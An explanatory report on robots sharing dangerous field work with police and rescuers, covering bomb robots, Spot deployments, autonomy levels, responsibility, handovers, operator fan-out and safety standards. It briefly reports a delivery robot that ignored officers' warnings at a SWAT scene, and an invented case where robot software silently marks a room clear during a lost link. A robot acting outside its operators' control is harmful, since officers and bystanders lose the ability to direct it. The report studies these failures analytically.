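# Accountability and Safety When Officers and Robots Share Dangerous Field Work

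## Robots that work beside officers, and the people responsible for them

Police officers, bomb technicians, firefighters, rescuers and soldiers use robots to inspect, and sometimes to work in, places that could kill a person. The robot carries a camera, and often an arm or a chemical sensor, up to a suspect package or into a house with a gunman inside. Someone at a safe distance drives it and watches the video. Other people then go in, stay out or fire tear gas based on what the video shows. "Officer" here means any trained person who shares such a task with a robot, though most of the documented cases come from police work. Whether the arrangement keeps people safe, and who has to answer when somebody gets hurt, depends a good deal on how much the robot does by itself and how much a person does by controlling it, a detail news reports tend to skip.

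### The machines in use

The bomb disposal robot came first. The British Army built one in 1972 to deal with suspected car bombs in Northern Ireland, according to the magazine Undark (2023). *A $100,000 Robot Dog Is Becoming Standard in Policing* (Kelly, 2025) reports that police bomb squads have relied on ground robots since the 1980s and adopted them more widely in the early 2000s. Most are low vehicles on tracks or wheels, with a camera and a gripper, which technicians use to inspect a device and disable it, or "render it safe". Siskiyou County in California shows one, an F6A, on its *Bomb Squad* page. Accreditation rules required every accredited US squad to own a robot by 2009, and Police Magazine put the number of accredited squads at more than 450 at about that time. The count is old, but it gives a sense of how widely bomb squads use robots as ordinary equipment.

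Four-legged robots are newer and much rarer. The most important one in policing is Spot, a 75-pound machine from the American company Boston Dynamics that climbs stairs and, with an optional arm, opens doors. In November 2025 the company told Kelly that more than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams (the heavily armed units that police call to sieges) in the United States and Canada were using Spot, and that about 2,000 were at work worldwide, most of them for industrial customers. These are the seller's own figures, but the growth looks real. *Quadruped Robots for Law Enforcement Applications* identified only a handful of American agencies that had bought one. CJTTEC, a testing centre linked to the US National Institute of Justice, wrote it around the start of 2024, judging by its references. Abroad, Italy's national police have Spots, and HuffPost Greece reported that Athens has given its municipal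 police a robot dog.

Spot starts at around $100,000, and the Massachusetts State Police paid about $250,000 for each of theirs, including add-ons. A high price does not always mean a better robot for the job. The police bomb unit in Western Australia had to return its Spot to the manufacturer after trouble with the leg joints, and found in exercises that it worked less precisely than a tracked bomb robot. According to CJTTEC, the unit now plans to use it mainly for scouting and for opening doors so the more reliable robots can get through.

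The largest recent American order comes from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports people who are in the country unlawfully. In late August 2026 it was looking to spend up to $2 million on Spots, ABC News reported in *ICE plans to purchase robot dogs* (2026). Contract records show that ICE has committed $1.3 million to Radeco, a Connecticut reseller, for four robots with accessories, according to Scripps News in *New records detail ICE's plan for four-legged robots named 'Spot'*. The price, about $325,000 a robot, includes cameras, radiation and toxic gas sensors, and a five-foot arm for looking on top of closets and bunk beds. ICE wrote that the robots would investigate tunnels at the southwest border and other dangerous places. It has not announced where it will deploy them or how it will train the agents who drive them.

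Police also send small drones into houses. In August 2026, police in Portland, Oregon, sent a drone and a ground robot into a home to find a man, who damaged both. Officers then sent in a dog, which subdued him although he hit it with a pipe, according to Police1's *Ore. suspect arrested after attacking K-9 with pipe* (2026). Officer.com's *California Deputies Used Drone With Magnet to Disarm Suspect During Standoff* (2026) describes a more direct use two months earlier, when Sacramento County deputies used a drone with a magnet to disarm a suspect. Short battery life limits drones indoors. John Ragosa, who operates Spot for the Massachusetts State Police, told Kelly that a drone's battery lasts 20 to 30 minutes, compared with about an hour and a half for Spot's.

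Police use drones as "first responders", flying them to an emergency call ahead of the patrol car. By February 2026, over 1,000 public safety agencies held the federal aviation waivers they need to run such a programme, according to Lipton (2026) in *Hundreds Of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across The Country*. An agency can hold a waiver without flying any drones. Cincinnati police run a drone programme, and by March 2026 their 25 drones covered roughly 90% of the city, according to Police1's *The hidden return on DFR*, which took the figures from a conference session sponsored by the drone maker Skydio.

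Search and fire services used robots long before robot dogs made the news. Rescuers sent PackBots, iRobot's small tracked machines, through the debris of the World Trade Center after the September 2001 attacks. New York's fire department owns two four-legged robots painted to look like dalmatians. Other robots put water on fires. The best known is probably Colossus, a tracked vehicle with a water cannon that Paris firefighters drove by remote control into Notre-Dame during the April 2019 fire. Some fire departments are also testing autonomous drones that could start fighting a wildfire before crews arrive, according to TechSpot's *First-responder drones are spreading rapidly across the US*.

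### The Massachusetts robot dog

An incident on Cape Cod shows what officers hope to get from these machines. On 6 March 2024, a man with a rifle fired on police in Barnstable and barricaded himself in a house. The Massachusetts State Police described the incident in *MSP Robot Dog 'Roscoe' Takes Bullets for His Human Law Enforcement Partners* (2024). Three troopers from the state bomb squad brought two PackBots and a Spot they had nicknamed Roscoe to help a SWAT team of local officers.

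Ragosa drove the Spot through the two top floors and cleared them, satisfying himself that nobody was there. He then took it down to the basement. He had cleared a closet and was about to open another door when the man came out of a bedroom with the rifle and knocked the robot over. Spot can right itself, so Ragosa got it back on its feet and walked it up the stairs behind the man. The man knocked it down again and raised his rifle towards it, and Ragosa's connection to the robot went dead. The troopers discovered only later that three bullets had hit it. The man also shot at a PackBot outside and missed. The SWAT team put tear gas into the house, and he surrendered soon afterwards.

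Nobody got hurt. Ragosa said afterwards that the robot "took the rounds that could have been meant for somebody else", according to Caplin News in *Massachusetts police robot dog prevents casualties*. That is plausible but uncertain, because without a robot the team might have walked into the basement, or it might have stayed outside and used the gas sooner. The police claim only that the robot removed the need to send in a person or a dog at that stage and "may have prevented" an exchange of gunfire. Their account comes from the agency that owned the robot and was already arranging a replacement, and CBS News relied on the same police statement for the shooting. The account is good evidence that a robot met an armed man before any officer did, but weak evidence about how many injuries robots prevent in general.

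### Who does the driving

There are three ways to run such a machine. In teleoperation a person commands each movement by remote control. In supervised autonomy the robot carries out parts of the task by itself while a person watches and can step in. A fully autonomous robot would do the whole task, surprises included, with nobody watching. (Engineers have finer scales.)

Officers operate police ground robots remotely, with some help from the robots' software. Ragosa chose every room that Roscoe entered, while the robot's software kept it balanced on the stairs. CJTTEC found that most police agencies with a robot dog steer it manually. The robot can step around small obstacles, and some models can open a door with little input, but picking up an object takes an operator. Military bases and factories use more autonomous robots for patrols and inspections, but CJTTEC found no such use in policing.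 That finding is about two years old, but later evidence is consistent with it. Kelly found in late 2025 that Spot still relied on human operators for decisions, and in its August 2026 notice ICE asked for "a remotely operated robotic capability".

Drones have moved further toward autonomy, and models that fly themselves under human supervision are already in service. TechSpot reported that newer first-responder drones launch themselves from a rooftop dock and fly to the address of an emergency call, so one operator can oversee several at once.

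Claims that police already use fully autonomous robots deserve suspicion. The trade site Police1 introduces its buying guide, *How to buy tactical robots (eBook)* (2020, since updated), by saying that "fully autonomous, AI-driven robots have become essential tools" for law enforcement, but the introduction names no department that has one and no incident in which one worked. Such claims may partly come from confusing what a robot can do with what police do with it. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Kelly that Spot can learn to run missions without a teleoperator, and it may well do so on factory inspection rounds. But the case people usually have in mind is the Barnstable robot, and the Boston broadcaster GBH reported that police controlled it remotely and that artificial intelligence did not run it.

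In June 2026, DoorDash's food delivery robot Dot drove into an area that police had closed off for a SWAT operation in Chandler, Arizona, and did not turn back when officers warned it. Nobody on the scene had control of the robot, so officers had to contact the company, which sent a technician to take it away. DoorDash responded that Dot had "stopped and waited safely", as Geo News reported in *Robot refuses to leave active SWAT scene in Arizona* (2026).

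### The people behind the robot

A police robot has several such people behind it, and they do not all work for the same employer.

The operator drives the robot, decides where its camera points, and tells the others what it shows. The officer on the ground decides how to enter and whether to shoot, often without having seen the video. In Barnstable, the operator was a state trooper, and the SWAT team came from local police forces on the Cape.

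A supervisor decides whether to send the robot and whether anyone follows it. Departments assign this authority to different ranks. Los Angeles planned to require a deputy chief's approval for each use of its robot dog, with notice to the chief, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *See Spot spy?* (2022).

The agency chooses the robot, writes the rules for it and trains the people who use it. Police in St. Petersburg, Florida, gave their Spot robot to the SWAT team, and three team members took a one-week course from the reseller, FlyMotion. FlyMotion had supplied the robot for $226,000, together with a long-range radio that Boston Dynamics did not then offer. A reseller can therefore determine how far the signal reaches and what the operator has practised, both of which matter a great deal in a siege.

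The manufacturer decides what the robot can do and sets limits on how customers may use it. Boston Dynamics forbids buyers to arm Spot or to use it to harm or intimidate anyone, and reserves the right to shut a robot down remotely if an agency arms it. The company told Scripps News that any suggestion that ICE's robots will support detentions or deportations "is false", a strong claim for a seller to make about a buyer's future conduct. Lipton, who researches police technology for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Kelly that the public cannot rely on a company's goodwill and needs legal rules.

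Finally, the software supplier, which may be the manufacturer or another firm, decides what the machine detects and how it displays the result. New software can change what a machine is used for, as when Flock Safety added licence plate reading to its drones in 2025.

### A house search that goes wrong

The following case is invented, and later sections return to it. A man with a gun has run into a house. The police department owns a four-legged robot that its chief chose two years ago. Software from a separate company scans the robot's video for people. The supervisor at the scene picks this robot over a tracked one or a dog, and tells the operator to search the ground floor room by room.

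The operator sits in a van and watches the video on a tablet. The supervisor has the same video on a larger screen but spends part of the search on the radio. The officer who will go in stands by the front door and cannot see the video. At the back bedroom, the operator stops the robot in the doorway and pans the camera across the room. The software detects nobody and marks the room clear on the map. The operator sees nobody either and repeats "clear" over the radio. The supervisor orders the entry. The officer walks into the bedroom and meets the man, who was lying on the floor behind the bed. She fires, and one of her bullets hits a lodger in the hallway beyond.

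Only the software goes beyond documented police practice. In Barnstable, a trooper, rather than a program, cleared the rooms. CJTTEC warns that robots may fail to search an area completely because they cannot get past some doors and obstacles. Officers do act on what a robot fails to find. In October 2022, the St. Petersburg team concluded from Spot's video that a kidnapper in a car had no firearm, and told the rescuers before they approached. The rescuers got the child out safely.

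### Five meanings of "responsible"

Who was responsible for the lodger's wound depends on what "responsible" means, so people who argue about such cases are often answering different questions.

Causing a harm means only being part of how it came about. The officer's shot caused the wound, and so did the operator's "clear", the supervisor's order and the armed man's decision to hide there. None of this shows that anyone did wrong. Causation is also the only sense in which the robot and its software are plainly responsible. Whether machines can cause a harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible, a "responsibility gap", is a separate dispute.

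Each role carries duties that exist before anything happens. The operator should watch the video and mention any parts of a room that the camera could not reach, and the supervisor should ask about them. The agency should train both, and the software company should tell the agency how often its program misses a person. Someone who fulfills their duties can still be a cause of harm.

A person can be blamed for a failure only if they had no good excuse for it. The officer had heard that the room was empty and could not check, so it would be harsh to blame her for walking in. Her decision to fire with a hallway behind her target should be judged separately. The operator has a weaker excuse, because he could see a bed on the screen and could have mentioned the space behind it.

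Accountability is the duty to explain and answer for an action to someone who can impose consequences. This duty applies even when no one is to blame and no harm was done. When the Los Angeles City Council approved the police department's Spot robot, it required quarterly reports on where and why officers used it and what resulted, so the department must account even for deployments in which nothing went wrong. In the invented case, the supervisor must account for ordering the entry even if the order was reasonable given what she knew.

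Liability is a legal obligation to compensate someone or undergo punishment. It can fall on someone who deserves no blame, such as an employer who must pay for an employee's honest mistake or a manufacturer who must pay for a defect it took proper care to avoid. Someone who does deserve blame can also escape liability if the law grants them immunity. The lodger might therefore receive money from the city even though no one in the police department deserves blame, or receive nothing even though the operator was careless.

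## How officer and robot divide a task and hand over control

In the invented house search, the operator steered the robot and the software marked the bedroom clear. Each did part of the searching, so working out who did what requires dividing the task more finely. Parasuraman and colleagues, writing about automation in general, split a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. In a search, these are sensing, interpreting, deciding and acting. *Variable Autonomy through Responsible Robotics* (Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues, 2024) describes the scheme in a review of 42 papers on robots that change how much they do by themselves.

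A person, a robot or the two together can do each part of the task. An officer can look round a door with a mirror, a robot can sweep its camera in a fixed pattern, or an operator can aim the robot's camera. The operator can interpret the video alone, software can label a room empty without anyone checking, or software can draw a box around a suspicious shape for the operator to judge. A supervisor can decide which room comes next, or the robot can either pick the nearest unexplored room itself or propose it and wait for approval. When the robot acts, the operator can command every movement, tap a point on a map for the robot to walk to by itself, or steer while software keeps the robot from hitting the door frame.

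An agency can settle each part of the task separately. In the hypothetical search, "remotely operated" would accurately describe the robot's legs but would be misleading if applied to the judgement that sent the officer in.

### A scale from one to ten

In 1978 Sheridan and Verplank, who were studying remotely controlled vehicles, set out ten levels of automation, each with less need for a person than the one before. Later authors changed the wording, and the table shows roughly the version that people usually quote. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) groups the levels by who leads, as shown in the right-hand column.

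| Level | What the machine does | Who leads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts | Human-led |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Human-led |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Human-led |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Human-led |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Shared |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time | Shared |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Robot-led |
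| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Robot-led |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it selects to | Robot-led |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Robot-led |

For an officer, the largest jump is probably between levels 5 and 6, because at level 6 the robot goes ahead even if the operator is busy on the radio, whereas at level 5 it does nothing.

Mavridou and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center and the University of Manchester collected 361 written requirements for human-robot teams from 14 sources, including standards from NASA, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). They sorted these into 6 categories and 21 subcategories, then fitted 412 of another 448 requirements into the same scheme. They classify each piece of work, rather than each robot, as robot, human or joint. When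 a robot fails, for example, the robot detects the failure, a person typically chooses the response, and the two carry it out together, so a single fault can involve all three classes within a minute. The taxonomy is useful as a checklist of what a buyer might demand. Five experts judged it coherent and practical, but nobody has used it to show that teams meeting the requirements do better in the field.

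According to Reinmund and colleagues, several critics have faulted the ten-level scale for implying that the person loses whatever control the machine gains. Shneiderman proposed rating human control and machine control separately, so that a system can be high on both. The robot dog in Barnstable fits his model better than the ten-level scale, because software controls its balance while a trooper controls its direction.

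Endsley's objection is more worrying for anyone who plans to keep a person in reserve. She argues that the more reliable the automation is, the less likely the person overseeing it is to know what is going on and be able to take over when it fails. If a robot needs help only once a shift, the person overseeing it may well have stopped paying attention by then.

### The steps of a handover

A handover passes control between a robot and a person during a task. Sheridan and Verplank distinguished sharing control, where both act at once, from trading it, where one acts and then the other. An operator who steers while software avoids the furniture is sharing control with the software. They need a handover only when one stops and the other has to carry on.

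A handover begins when the robot meets an obstacle it cannot pass, a sensor fails, or the operator sees something and wants to take control. These triggers can be sudden or gradual. When a navigation system becomes slightly less accurate every minute, for example, there is no obvious moment to sound an alarm.

The next step is to alert the operator. The requirements that Mavridou and colleagues collected include one from US federal regulations that warnings reach at least two senses. This would be useful in a police van, where an operator listening to three people on the radio could easily miss a beep but might feel the controller vibrate.

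The person then has to regain awareness of the situation, which is usually the hard part. Researchers divide situation awareness into perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and predicting what will happen next. The operator has to see that the robot has stopped in the hallway, understand that a door has swung against its leg, and realise that the robot will block the officers coming in behind it. A bare "fault" message helps only with perceiving the problem. Mavridou and colleagues therefore want the robot to report the type of error and how severe it is.

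The operator can give a useful command only at this point. He then needs confirmation that the robot received it and that he has control. Under an FAA requirement in the collection, the system must indicate whether it or the person is expected to perform a particular operation at a given time. Without that indication, the operator and the robot may each wait for the other, or the operator may push the stick while the robot is still following its own plan.

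A handover can also fail if the operator has left his seat or misunderstood the alert. For such cases, the taxonomy has a class of requirements for the robot to stay in a safe state and keep warning of its condition. All five experts thought it essential to monitor the humans in the team, but they warned that a machine can measure physical performance much more easily than what a person has understood.

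### Seven and a half seconds

A moving robot covers ground while its operator responds to an alert. Suppose a rescue robot is travelling down a dark corridor at 1 metre per second when its sensors detect an injured person lying 6 metres ahead. It will reach the person in 6 seconds. If the operator needs 1.5 seconds to notice the alert, 4 seconds to understand it and 2 seconds to give the command to stop, the command will come after 7.5 seconds, which is 1.5 seconds after the robot has hit the person.

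The operator had every right to intervene, and a working stop button, and neither was any use. For intervention to work, the following has to hold:

speed × (time to notice + time to understand + time to command + signal delay) + braking distance < distance to the hazard

Ignoring signal delay and braking, the robot would have to detect people from more than 7.5 metres away or travel slower than 0.8 metres per second. Alternatively, it could slow down or stop before the operator responds. If it halved its speed on detecting the person, it would take 12 seconds to arrive, leaving the operator 4.5 seconds to spare. If it made a protective stop, an automatic halt meant to prevent injury to someone nearby, the operator could take as long as needed, but the robot would sometimes stop unnecessarily.

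This arithmetic exposes a gap in a NASA requirement that the taxonomy quotes. When a robot exceeds its safety threshold, it must either take protective action or ask the operator to take control safely. In the corridor, a robot that merely asked would comply with the wording and still run the person over. A second FAA requirement is better here, because it bases the timing of early warnings on how long the user needs to adjust. (Whether anyone may fairly blame an operator who was bound to be late is a question about responsibility.)

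The 7.5 seconds are invented, but *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) reports measured delays. Twelve people, nine of whom had piloting experience, each supervised four simulated military drones while a computer logged how long a drone in trouble had to wait. The mean wait was 264 seconds when the operator had not noticed the problem. Once an operator had selected the drone, working out a solution and sending it took 82 seconds on average. These times do not apply to a robot in a corridor, because replanning an air strike takes much longer than stopping a robot and the simulation ran faster than real time. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting in the quieter missions and 72% in the busier ones. If anything similar holds for ground robots, an agency would gain more from alerts that people notice than from faster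 controls.

### When the link weakens

Radio tends to work worst where rescuers most want a robot, such as in basements, tunnels and collapsed buildings. With a good connection, an operator can drive a rescue robot directly. When the connection is poor, Reinmund and colleagues explain, the robot may have to do more by itself to continue the rescue, because commands may arrive late or not at all. They call this variable autonomy, meaning that the robot's level of autonomy changes with its situation during the operation.

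Some robot functions depend on the link more than others. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) explain in *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* that a humanoid robot's planning can tolerate a slow network, but its balance has to run on the machine. One system they describe interprets images and language 10 times a second and generates movements 120 times a second. A delay that only stops a wheeled robot can make a walking one fall over. A robot with legs therefore needs some autonomy even under the strictest remote control. What it should physically do when the connection between operator and robot breaks (a lost link) is a matter for safety rules.

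The operator may also not know that the mode has changed, because a robot that takes over when the link is failing has to signal this over the same link. In the invented search, suppose the picture freezes as the robot reaches the back bedroom, and the robot finishes panning its camera by itself and marks the room clear. When the video returns ten seconds later, the operator sees the robot in the doorway and the room marked clear, much as he would if he had panned the camera himself. He may say "clear" on the radio without realising that no person has looked behind the bed.

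In *Accountability for the Actions of Robots*, by Calo, Chizeck and colleagues, the engineer Howard Chizeck described the same imbalance to a panel of lawyers and engineers. He said that a robot with good sensors always has information about what the person is doing, but the person may not know what the robot was doing or was about to do, especially in an emergency handover. When the link failed in the Barnstable shooting, the police could not tell that bullets had hit the robot, although that case involved no change of autonomy.

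Ten of the 361 requirements that Mavridou and colleagues collected concern telling the operator that the robot has changed mode. One of them, from NASA, requires notice whenever the mode of a safety-critical operation changes. Notice is not enough over a bad link, because it may never arrive. A display could show the age of the last signal, so that an operator who sees "manual control, 12 seconds ago" treats the current mode as unknown. The robot could also wait for the operator to take control deliberately once the link returns. A comparable ISO rule lets industrial robots resume autonomous work after a detected failure only when someone restarts them from outside the shared workspace.

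Researchers have studied variable autonomy for decades, but little of this work has reached policing. Much of their debate is about who should start a change in the robot's level of autonomy, why and when. Reinmund and colleagues found no qualitative evidence about how people experience working with such robots. Before an agency buys one, it would be useful to have an officer's account of losing track of who was driving.

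### How many robots can one person run?

If a robot can work alone for a while, its operator can use the time to run a second one. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, gave the name "fan-out" to the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. Two times determine it. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to bring it back up. Olsen and Goodrich added the two and divided by the interaction time (they called it "interaction effort"), which is the same as:

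fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Dividing neglect time by interaction time gives the number of other robots the operator can attend to while the first one works alone, and the "plus one" counts the first robot. If the neglect time is 40 seconds and the interaction time is 20, the operator instructs robot A until second 20, B until second 40 and C until second 60, when A's 40 seconds run out and the operator has to return to it. The operator can therefore run three robots. With a fourth, A would stand idle for 20 seconds in every round.

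Cummings and Mitchell objected that robots also wait while the operator is busy with another robot or hasn't noticed that they need attention. They added this waiting to the interaction time. With 20 seconds of waiting, the calculation becomes 40 ÷ (20 + 20) + 1 = 2, so the operator can run two robots instead of three.

Most ground robots in police service are teleoperated, so their neglect time is close to zero and their fan-out is one. The formula matters more for first-responder drones, because one operator can already oversee several.

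*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) states the assumptions that the robots are identical and independent, meaning that no robot can do another's job and none affects how well another performs. The result is an upper bound, not a forecast. For a mixed team, each robot's neglect time must be long enough for the operator to deal with the others. The times also depend on the surroundings and the operators, so Crandall and colleagues advise measuring them with people who have the same skills as the eventual users.

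Most of these assumptions fail in a house search. The robots' tasks are not independent, because a gunman can walk from a room that one robot has searched into a room that another has just left. Neglect time also varies. A drone may need no attention for two minutes while it flies to an address, then need constant attention over the scene. An operator who can comfortably oversee three drones in transit will have trouble if two of them arrive together.

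Another problem in the example with three robots is that the operator is busy for all 60 seconds of every minute. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. With two robots and no waiting, the operator would be busy for 40 seconds of every minute, or 67% of the time, just below that level. The formula's maximum is therefore a poor number to use in a staffing plan.

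### Tests with real operators

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, tested the idea in 2004 with a slightly different formula. They divided activity time, the time a robot makes progress after a command, by interaction time, without adding one. The two versions agree when the robot keeps working throughout the interaction, as a car does while someone steers it. Groups of eight people competed for prize money, each searching simulated mazes for 10 targets with 18 robots available. On average, people kept 1.5 robots active when the robots stopped at the first obstacle, 2.9 when they bounced off obstacles and 5.1 when they planned a way round them. In mazes with fewer obstacles, the average for the planning robots rose to 9.1. When Olsen and Wood made the simplest robots move faster, the average for those robots fell to 0.89, so people could not keep even one going all the time.

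The results support the formula only indirectly. Interaction happens mostly in the operator's head, so Olsen and Wood could not time it. They calculated interaction time from the formula instead and checked whether it was the same for all three kinds of robot, which had the same controls. It was the same in the first two competitions, but on a smaller display that forced people to scroll, it was higher for the simplest robots than for the other two. An earlier attempt to measure neglect time in advance, by letting robots run until they got stuck, gave values that were much too high, because people stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end and often did not trust it to solve small problems.

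Crandall and colleagues first had 40 students guide simulated robots through mazes. After 30 seconds of neglect, a robot that followed a series of map points was still working at about 40% of its capacity, while a robot under joystick control, or one with instructions only for the next junction, had dropped to about zero. Eight people then repeated part of the experiment with a real robot in a condemned building that the researchers had filled with boxes. The robot with map points again withstood neglect better, but it did worse than the other when it had the operator's attention, largely because it could not always determine its exact position. A police robot in an unfamiliar house could well have the same trouble.

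In the most direct test, Crandall and colleagues measured neglect and interaction times with 13 people, used those times to predict how quickly one person with three robots would finish a search, and gave the task to 24 others. The predictions were close in simple mazes. In complex mazes with the more basic controls, people finished much faster than predicted. They had parked the robots in different areas and waited for a target to appear near one of them. This helped them but broke the assumption of independence.

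In the drone experiment, Cummings and Mitchell compared four kinds of computer assistance. Including the time drones spent waiting for the operator lowered the predicted number of drones per operator by 36% to 67% in the busier missions. The reduction was 36% even when the computer armed and fired by itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds (level 6 on the ten-level scale). People struggled most with a version that warned of busy periods ahead and recommended schedule changes, because they kept trying to perfect the schedule and lost track of the drones. The ranking is shaky because only three people used each version, but it is a useful warning that advice meant to save an operator's attention can also take it up.

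Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Fan-Out Revisited*, that both common versions of the formula overestimated how many robots people could run. Their own model did better. It splits neglect time into how long a robot can manage by itself and how long the operator thinks it can. The first sets the upper limit on how many robots a person can run, and people fall further short of that limit as the gap between the two times grows. This fits what Olsen and Wood saw on their videotapes. An agency could therefore buy a more capable robot and gain nothing until its operators came to rely on the extra capability.

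A department could instead add operators. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo combined an experiment on several operators with a computer simulation, which suggested that operators may be more effective below their maximum capacity. In *Multi-human multi-robot interaction*, Miyauchi, Talamali and Millard (2025) randomly paired 52 people, who could share a swarm's robots with their partners while working on tasks in different places. Sharing robots adds a handover between operators to the one between operator and robot, and a robot may wait in a hallway for help while each operator assumes the other is helping it.

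## Safety rules before, during and after a deployment

A robot waiting for help in a hallway is in the way of anyone who needs to leave through it. It may also restart without warning or fall on someone. Factories have detailed rules for such hazards, but the main international standard for factory robots does not apply to law enforcement or the military. A police department therefore has to assemble its own safety rules from robot tests, bomb squad practice, aviation law and the parts of factory engineering that still work in someone's home.

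### Before the robot goes in

The first step is a hazard analysis, which means listing the ways the robot could hurt someone and judging how likely and serious each one is. ISO's general machinery standard, ISO 12100, ranks the remedies: remove the hazard by changing the design, then add guards or automatic stops, and leave only the remaining risk to warnings and training. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of the factory robot standard, ISO 10218. The new edition requires designers to consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and it lists 22 tasks that the analysis of a finished installation has to consider, up from 10.

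A department could draw up a similar list for the invented house search. The robot might slip on the stairs with an officer below it, its arm might close on someone's hand, a bullet might damage its battery, or it might stop in the only doorway. Some remedies cost nothing, such as keeping everyone off the stairs below the robot.

The department also needs to know whether the robot can climb those stairs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has developed test methods for response robots, which the standards body ASTM International publishes. They cover areas such as mobility, radio range, camera sharpness and object handling. In the stair test, ASTM E2804, an operator repeatedly drives the robot over a flight of stairs from a control station, without seeing or hearing it directly. The score is the number of successful repetitions and their average time.

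Ten successes in ten attempts are enough for NIST's usual claim of 80% reliability with 80% confidence. A robot that completes only 80% of its climbs would succeed ten times in a row about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), so ten straight successes are decent evidence that the robot does better than that. But a robot that fails 10% of its climbs would still complete all ten about 35% of the time, so a department that wants to rule out such a robot needs many more repetitions.

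These tests measure the operator and the robot together, so a vendor's score is optimistic if the vendor used its best driver. The course is also useful for training, because a department can compare a new operator with an expert on the same stairs.

Formal qualifications vary widely between professions. American bomb technicians train at the FBI's Hazardous Devices School in Alabama and must recertify every three years. Their national guidelines favour working on a device remotely wherever possible, so using a robot is a routine part of the job. Drone pilots need a certificate under the FAA's standard small-drone rules, but the exam is written, so it doesn't test whether they can fly through a stairwell. For fire departments and other public safety agencies, the National Fire Protection Association's standard 2400 adds guidance on running a drone programme, qualifying its staff and maintaining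 the aircraft. There seems to be no comparable national licence for driving a police robot dog, and in St. Petersburg the reseller did the training.

### Zones, radio calls and stop buttons

A bomb scene has two danger zones. The larger one depends on the explosive. For a five-pound pipe bomb, the minimum distance on the US government's bomb threat stand-off card is 70 feet, and the preferred distance is 1,200 feet. The smaller zone extends only a few metres around the robot and moves with it. Officers can easily forget this second zone because they think of the robot as protection.

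The simplest rule for the smaller zone is that nobody approaches until the operator has stopped the robot and said so. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a factory cell that works in a similar way. After any stop, someone has to clear the area and confirm this on a control panel before the humanoid can move again. At a siege, a radio exchange could serve the same purpose. The officer asks to approach, the operator takes his hands off the controls and answers "robot stopped", and he keeps them off until she reports that she is clear.

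Part 2 of the factory robot standard (ISO, 2025) has separate clauses for normal, emergency and protective stops. A normal stop ends ordinary work. A person triggers an emergency stop, usually with a red button, and a protective stop is automatic. Ding and colleagues treat the emergency stop as a supplement to their main protection, a light curtain (a row of beams across the open side of the cell), because the curtain does not depend on anyone noticing the danger and reaching a button in time.

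Police robots make it harder to decide who should be able to press the stop button. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 edition sets out rules for remote control and for the priority of local control over it. Giving local control priority makes sense in a factory, where the person next to the robot is usually a colleague who can see what is wrong. In a siege, that person may be the gunman, who could disable the robot if its stop button were within any bystander's reach. A department has to weigh that risk against the danger to an officer or hostage whose sleeve is caught in the robot's arm.

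### How far away is far enough?

In the factory method called speed and separation monitoring, sensors measure the distance between a person and a robot, and the robot slows or stops before the two can touch. The minimum distance, as *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) sets it out, is:

S = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

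Here v_h is the person's speed towards the robot and v_r is the robot's speed towards the person. T_r is the time the robot takes to react, T_s is the time it then takes to stop, and S_s is the distance it covers while stopping. C allows for how far a hand or other body part can intrude before the sensor detects it, and Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in locating the person and the robot.

Suppose an officer walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres per second while it drives towards her at 1 metre per second. The robot needs 0.2 seconds to react, then another 0.5 seconds to stop, during which it travels 0.3 metres.

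- The officer walks 1.6 × (0.2 + 0.5) = 1.12 metres.
- The robot travels 1 × 0.2 = 0.20 metres before it starts braking.
- It travels another 0.30 metres while braking.

The total is 1.62 metres before allowances. If the sensor detects her at exactly that distance, the robot stops just as she touches it, so the allowances are the entire safety margin. For a small robot arm, *Distributed Virtual Model Control* used 8 centimetres for intrusion and 2 centimetres for each measurement error, which would raise the distance here to 1.74 metres. A robot estimating its own position in an unfamiliar house would need larger allowances.

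Slowing the robot reduces the separation distance it needs. With the same braking force, halving its speed halves the stopping time and cuts the stopping distance to a quarter. The separation distance becomes 1.6 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.075, or about 0.90 metres. Factories often slow robots gradually. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells in which a laser scanner monitors an outer warning field and an inner protective field. The robot runs at full speed when both are empty, slows in proportion as a person crosses the warning field, and stops when the person reaches the protective field. If the protective field ended at 1.62 metres and the warning field at 3.62, the robot would run at half speed when a person was 2.62 metres away.

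A single distance reading can still be misleading. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) points out that a person and a robot may come much closer during braking than they were when the sensor measured the gap. Its method predicts the smallest distance between them during the whole stop and limits the robot's commands accordingly. Safety margins can also vary with how predictable the person is. Busellato and colleagues, whose work Nguyen and colleagues review, adjusted a robot arm's margin to the uncertainty in its predictions of hand movements, and violations of the safety zone fell about tenfold.

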